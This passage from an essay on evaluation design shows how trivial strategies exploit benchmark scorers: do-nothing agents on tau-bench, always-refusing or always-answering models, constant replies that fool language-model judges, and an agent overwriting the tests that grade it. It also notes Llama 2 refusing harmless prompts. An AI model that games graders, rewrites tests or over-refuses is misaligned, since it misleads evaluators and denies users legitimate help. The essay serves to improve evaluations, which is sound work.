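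Using a language model as the grader adds a separate problem, because some fixed replies get high marks from it on any question.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Tau-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in June 2024, tests whether an agent can serve the customers of a simulated airline or shop. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks things up in a database, and changes the database where the airline's or shop's rules allow it. The scorer then checks whether the database ends in the right state and, on some tasks, whether the agent's messages contain required text.

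On many tasks the agent should refuse. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket, see that the rules forbid a refund, and tell the customer. The database should then end up unchanged. If the task has no required text either, an agent can pass without doing anything.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the 50 airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

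The do-nothing agent also looks reliable. Tau-bench reports how often an agent passes a task on all of several attempts, and a real agent's figure usually falls as the number of attempts rises. The do-nothing agent passes the same 19 airline tasks every time, so its figure stays at 38%.

An agent that prints all the data it can find scores slightly higher, at 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. It passes a few more tasks because the scorer accepts the required text anywhere in the agent's messages, and that text can be as short as "4".

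Doing nothing is a constant policy, like never forecasting a tornado. If a tester reports separate scores, an agent that does nothing gets 100% on tasks that need neither a database change nor a required text and 0% on the rest, so its J is zero. But it still gets full marks on 19 tasks without reading any tickets. To prevent that, the scorer has to check what the agent looked up or what it told the customer. A silent agent would fail this check, and an agent that refuses every request would fail the tasks that need a change.

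Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score wouldn't work, because a competent agent also passes the 19 tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. The GPT-4o agent's 35% is an average of 17.5 tasks out of 50. Those passes could all be among the 19, or the agent could have failed all 19 and passed 56% of the other 31. Distinguishing these cases requires separate scores for the two groups of tasks.

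Zhu and colleagues also published a checklist for people who build tests of agents. Four of its items apply here:

- The scorer should not reward an agent for listing every possible answer.
- The right answer should be too complex to guess.
- The right final state should be too complex to reach by trivial changes.
- The published results should include a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

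Of the ten well-known benchmarks checked against the checklist, seven had flaws in how they set up tasks, seven had flaws in how they graded them, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The checklist's item about complex final states doesn't help with tasks the agent should refuse, because the right final state is the unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged no matter how complex it is.

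### Did later versions fix the problem?

The fix was only partial. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of tau-bench's 115 retail tasks (4.3%). This is slightly below the earlier 6.0%, but the two teams may have used different versions of the tasks.

A successor, tau²-bench, has since changed its scoring, and *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the rules of two releases. The October 2025 release scored airline and retail tasks with the same two checks as the original. The March 2026 release keeps both checks for airline tasks but only the database check for retail tasks. For 40 of the 114 retail tasks, a language model also judges whether statements about the conversation are true or false, while the other 74 depend on the database alone.

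An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass every airline task that requires no change and no text, and any of those 74 retail tasks that require no change. The number of such tasks is less clear because the release also changed some of the tasks.

Most of the announced repairs dealt with other faults. Sierra's announcement of *𝜏³-Bench* describes corrections to wrong expected actions, ambiguous tasks and loose criteria, many of them prompted by outside audits, but doesn't mention the do-nothing agent. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a reduced version on a Princeton University leaderboard, keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The stated reasons for dropping the others include wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and impossible requests, but not that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

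Refusals remain common in the newer benchmark. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies them as the tasks where scoring the outcome gives a different result from scoring the agent's behaviour.

The do-nothing tasks can also distort corrections to other errors. Tau-bench grades a run only if the agent or the simulated customer ends it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that many runs by an agent program called the Generalist never ended properly and so counted as failures. Grading those runs too raised its success rate on 41 airline tasks from 0.30 to 0.43. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, and a run passes those as long as it changes nothing. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller rise is better evidence of solved tasks, because each newly passed run contained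 the required change.

Counting an unfinished run as a failure can also make a constant policy look best. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trained controllers to choose an agent's next action in tau²-bench. To estimate each action's value, the researchers copied a conversation, forced the action, and ran the copy for a fixed number of turns. Any copy that hadn't ended by then scored zero. Handing off the conversation was the only action that ended it immediately, so no other action could score above zero. The controllers chose the same action in all 6,771 decisions, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't interpret the result.

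### Refusing everything

Safety tests often give a model harmful requests, such as how to make a weapon, and count how often it refuses. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" scores 100%.

Testers can catch this program by adding harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) does this with 250 harmless prompts and includes 200 harmful ones for contrast. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original safety instructions, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright.

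On the whole set, always refusing is right 44% of the time and always complying is right 56% of the time. Separate rates for harmful and harmless requests are more informative than this pooled accuracy, and some developers now publish both. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports how the models handled harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones.

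How useful the second rate is depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. If they are all about recipes and holidays, a filter that refuses any message containing "kill" or "bomb" will do well on both rates. The filter fails on prompts like those in *XSTest*, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. But once such prompts are public, developers can train on them, and a model may learn to answer them without getting better at judging unfamiliar ones.

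Both rates must also come from the same setup. Otherwise, a developer could measure refusals of harmful requests with an extra filter on and refusals of harmless requests with it off. Each rate would be accurate, but no product would have both.

### Answering everything

Most question-answering tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model is right with probability *q*, answering earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. So answering never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

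Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring rewards models for guessing, and helps to explain why they continue to state falsehoods with confidence. They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

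*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is zero when *q* = *t* and positive only when *q* is larger. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is three points. The rule has the same form as the one for stopping when the two mistakes have different costs.

OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The penalised scores below are calculated from OpenAI's figures, and the last row is for a program that never answers.

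| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Either penalty reverses the order.

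However, with either penalty, the program that never answers beats both models. This comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty, and they might otherwise have abstained more often. But it shows that a table of penalised scores needs a row for always abstaining, just as a table of ordinary scores needs one for guessing.

The choice of *t* is also open to dispute. A doctor may want *t* = 0.95, while somebody looking for ideas may accept 0.3. Reporting scores at several thresholds helps, but the ranking may differ between thresholds.

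High thresholds also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If 2% of the key is wrong, a model that knows every answer loses ten points on each of those questions, the one it should have earned plus the nine-point penalty, so its average falls from 1 to 0.8. A less knowledgeable model that abstains on the right questions could score higher.

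Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, objected in *The Conversation* (2025) that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to, for example, 30% of their questions. That may be true, but it is an argument about which threshold a product should use. A company that wants its chatbot to guess can still measure how often the guesses are wrong.

### Deciding only the easy cases

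Another way to stop rewarding guesses is to divide right answers by questions attempted. On this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22/48, or 46%, and o4-mini gets 24/99, or 24%. But a program that answers one question correctly and skips the rest gets 100%.

A trivial strategy can satisfy the pharmacy study's measure of question quality because the measure covers only the turns on which the model chose to continue. It can also satisfy the precision half of Ask-F1, since an agent can raise its precision by asking only the questions it is most sure about.

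A similar problem arises when testers stop an evaluation early. Running two agents on a whole benchmark is expensive, so a tester may want to stop once it is clear which is better. In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) use a rule that classifies the new agent as better by a required margin, not better by that margin, or still undecided, based on the tasks both agents have finished.

The rule gives a verdict only if the finished tasks cover every group in the benchmark, such as every software project. It also resamples the finished tasks at random many times, and gives a verdict only if at most 5% of the samples support the opposite verdict. Huang and Shen tested the rule on completed public results by hiding the later tasks and comparing each verdict with the full record.

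A rule like this can avoid errors by deciding very little, and a rule that never decided anything would make none. On SWE-bench Verified, after a quarter of the tasks, the rule met its target of at most 5% errors but left 93.64% of the comparisons undecided.

Huang and Shen therefore also require the rule to leave at most 25% of comparisons undecided. The table shows how much of each benchmark the rule then needs to determine whether one agent scores higher than another by any margin.

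| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed | Undecided at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | 15% | 20.60% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 20% | 23.61% |
| tau-bench | 25% | 23.35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 24.22% |
| SWE-bench Lite | more than 95% | 27.25% (at 95%) |

The limit on undecided comparisons matters because a rule could otherwise keep its error rates low by deciding very few comparisons. Huang and Shen also keep undecided comparisons in the denominator of their error rates, so that a rule can't look accurate by deciding only easy cases. That makes sense for a success rate, but it has the opposite effect on an error rate, because every undecided comparison lowers the rate. On SWE-bench Verified after a quarter of the tasks, the rule decided only 6.36% of comparisons. If those decisions were split evenly between the two possible verdicts, three quarters of them could have been wrong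 without either error rate exceeding 5%.

Nothing suggests the rule did this badly, but the error rate alone can't rule it out. If at most 25% of comparisons were undecided, a 5% error rate means that at most about 7% of the decisions were wrong. It would be simpler to report the share of comparisons decided and the share of those decisions that were right.

Separate error rates for the two verdicts are still needed to detect policies that always give the same verdict. On tau-bench, the new agent was better by more than ten points in only 2 of 12 comparisons, so a rule that always answered "not better" would be right 83% of the time. For contrast, Huang and Shen tried a policy that had to decide after running a quarter of the tasks, cheapest first. It used only 11.51% of the new agent's full cost on average, but it was wrong on both comparisons where the new agent was better by more than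 ten points.

Under the limit, a rule may still skip a quarter of the comparisons. It will tend to skip the closest ones, which may be the ones that matter to a buyer choosing between two similar agents. Huang and Shen acknowledge that the 25% limit is a matter of choice. They add that their replays don't guarantee the same error rates in a live evaluation, where someone who checks the results repeatedly has more chances to stop on a lucky streak.

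### Constant replies that fool a judge

All of these repairs require a grader that can recognise a right answer. For open-ended questions, the grader is often a language model that compares two replies and picks the better one.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) shows that a single fixed reply can score highly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test of chatbots. The researchers submitted the same irrelevant reply to every question, and it achieved an 86.5% win rate after the benchmark's correction for length. The reply imitates the layout of the judge's instructions, which confuses the judge about which text to compare. The researchers improved the reply with an automated search that didn't use the test's questions.

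Matched pairs don't help when a fixed reply fools the judge. If two questions need different answers, the reply can be right on at most one of them, but the judge marks it right on both, so C, S and pair credit would all look excellent.

Zheng and colleagues tried rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out unnatural text, but found that neither was enough. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that some judges that compare a reply with a known answer will accept a reply that is only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". They retrained a judge on such empty openings, marked as wrong, which made it much harder to fool this way, though the training covers only the kinds of reply that someone thought to include.

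Zhu and colleagues report that an empty reply passes some tasks on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, because the language-model judge accepts it when the correct answer is "N/A".

One inexpensive check is to submit a good reply to one question as the reply to another. It should almost always lose, so if a judge still prefers it, the judge's preference doesn't depend on the question. This catches constant replies without anyone guessing their wording, provided at least one tested model uses them. It doesn't catch a judge that prefers long or confident replies if they are on topic.

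### Running the trivial strategies first

Before publishing a metric, a tester can run every trivial strategy through the scorer. For most tests, the list includes an empty submission, a constant reply, random choices, always refusing, always answering, never answering, and printing everything available. It should also include a correctly formatted submission with invented content.

Zhang and colleagues did this to their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. They submitted three files to the original scorer, each with the same tidy log:

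| Submission | Original score | Score against the true records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| The 2,345 correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

The original scorer did not check whether the records were true. To score correctness, for example, it compared the number of records with the number the agent itself had declared. Comparing the submission with the true records fixed this.

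Running a trivial strategy can also improve a test before release. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, the researchers also tested a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. After an early run, they tightened two checks, dropped one and replaced another because random key presses passed them too easily. In the final version, the script passes each check in fewer than half of its sessions. Its mean overall score is still 31.31, partly because it always reaches the end of the experiment, so an agent's score should be judged against a baseline of 31 rather than zero.

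Sometimes the result is reassuring. Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, and it scored 0%.

A metric can give every trivial strategy a low score and still be flawed. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software work, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests that grade it, a flaw that scoring an empty submission would not reveal.

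The score may also measure something other than the model. When Zhang and colleagues graded ComtradeBench submissions against the true records, all seven models still got perfect scores. The program around the models retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the file, so every model's submission contained the same data. Once the models had to do this work themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to 1.

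Language-model judges are the hardest scorers to test this way. Zhang and colleagues' probes make no calls to a language model, so they can't test these judges. A tester can pay for the calls and try a few fixed replies, but a judge that rejects ordinary replies may still accept an unusual one. When Zheng and colleagues published their result, a simpler persuasive reply from earlier work won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval, so a tester who had tried only that reply would have thought the judge was safe.
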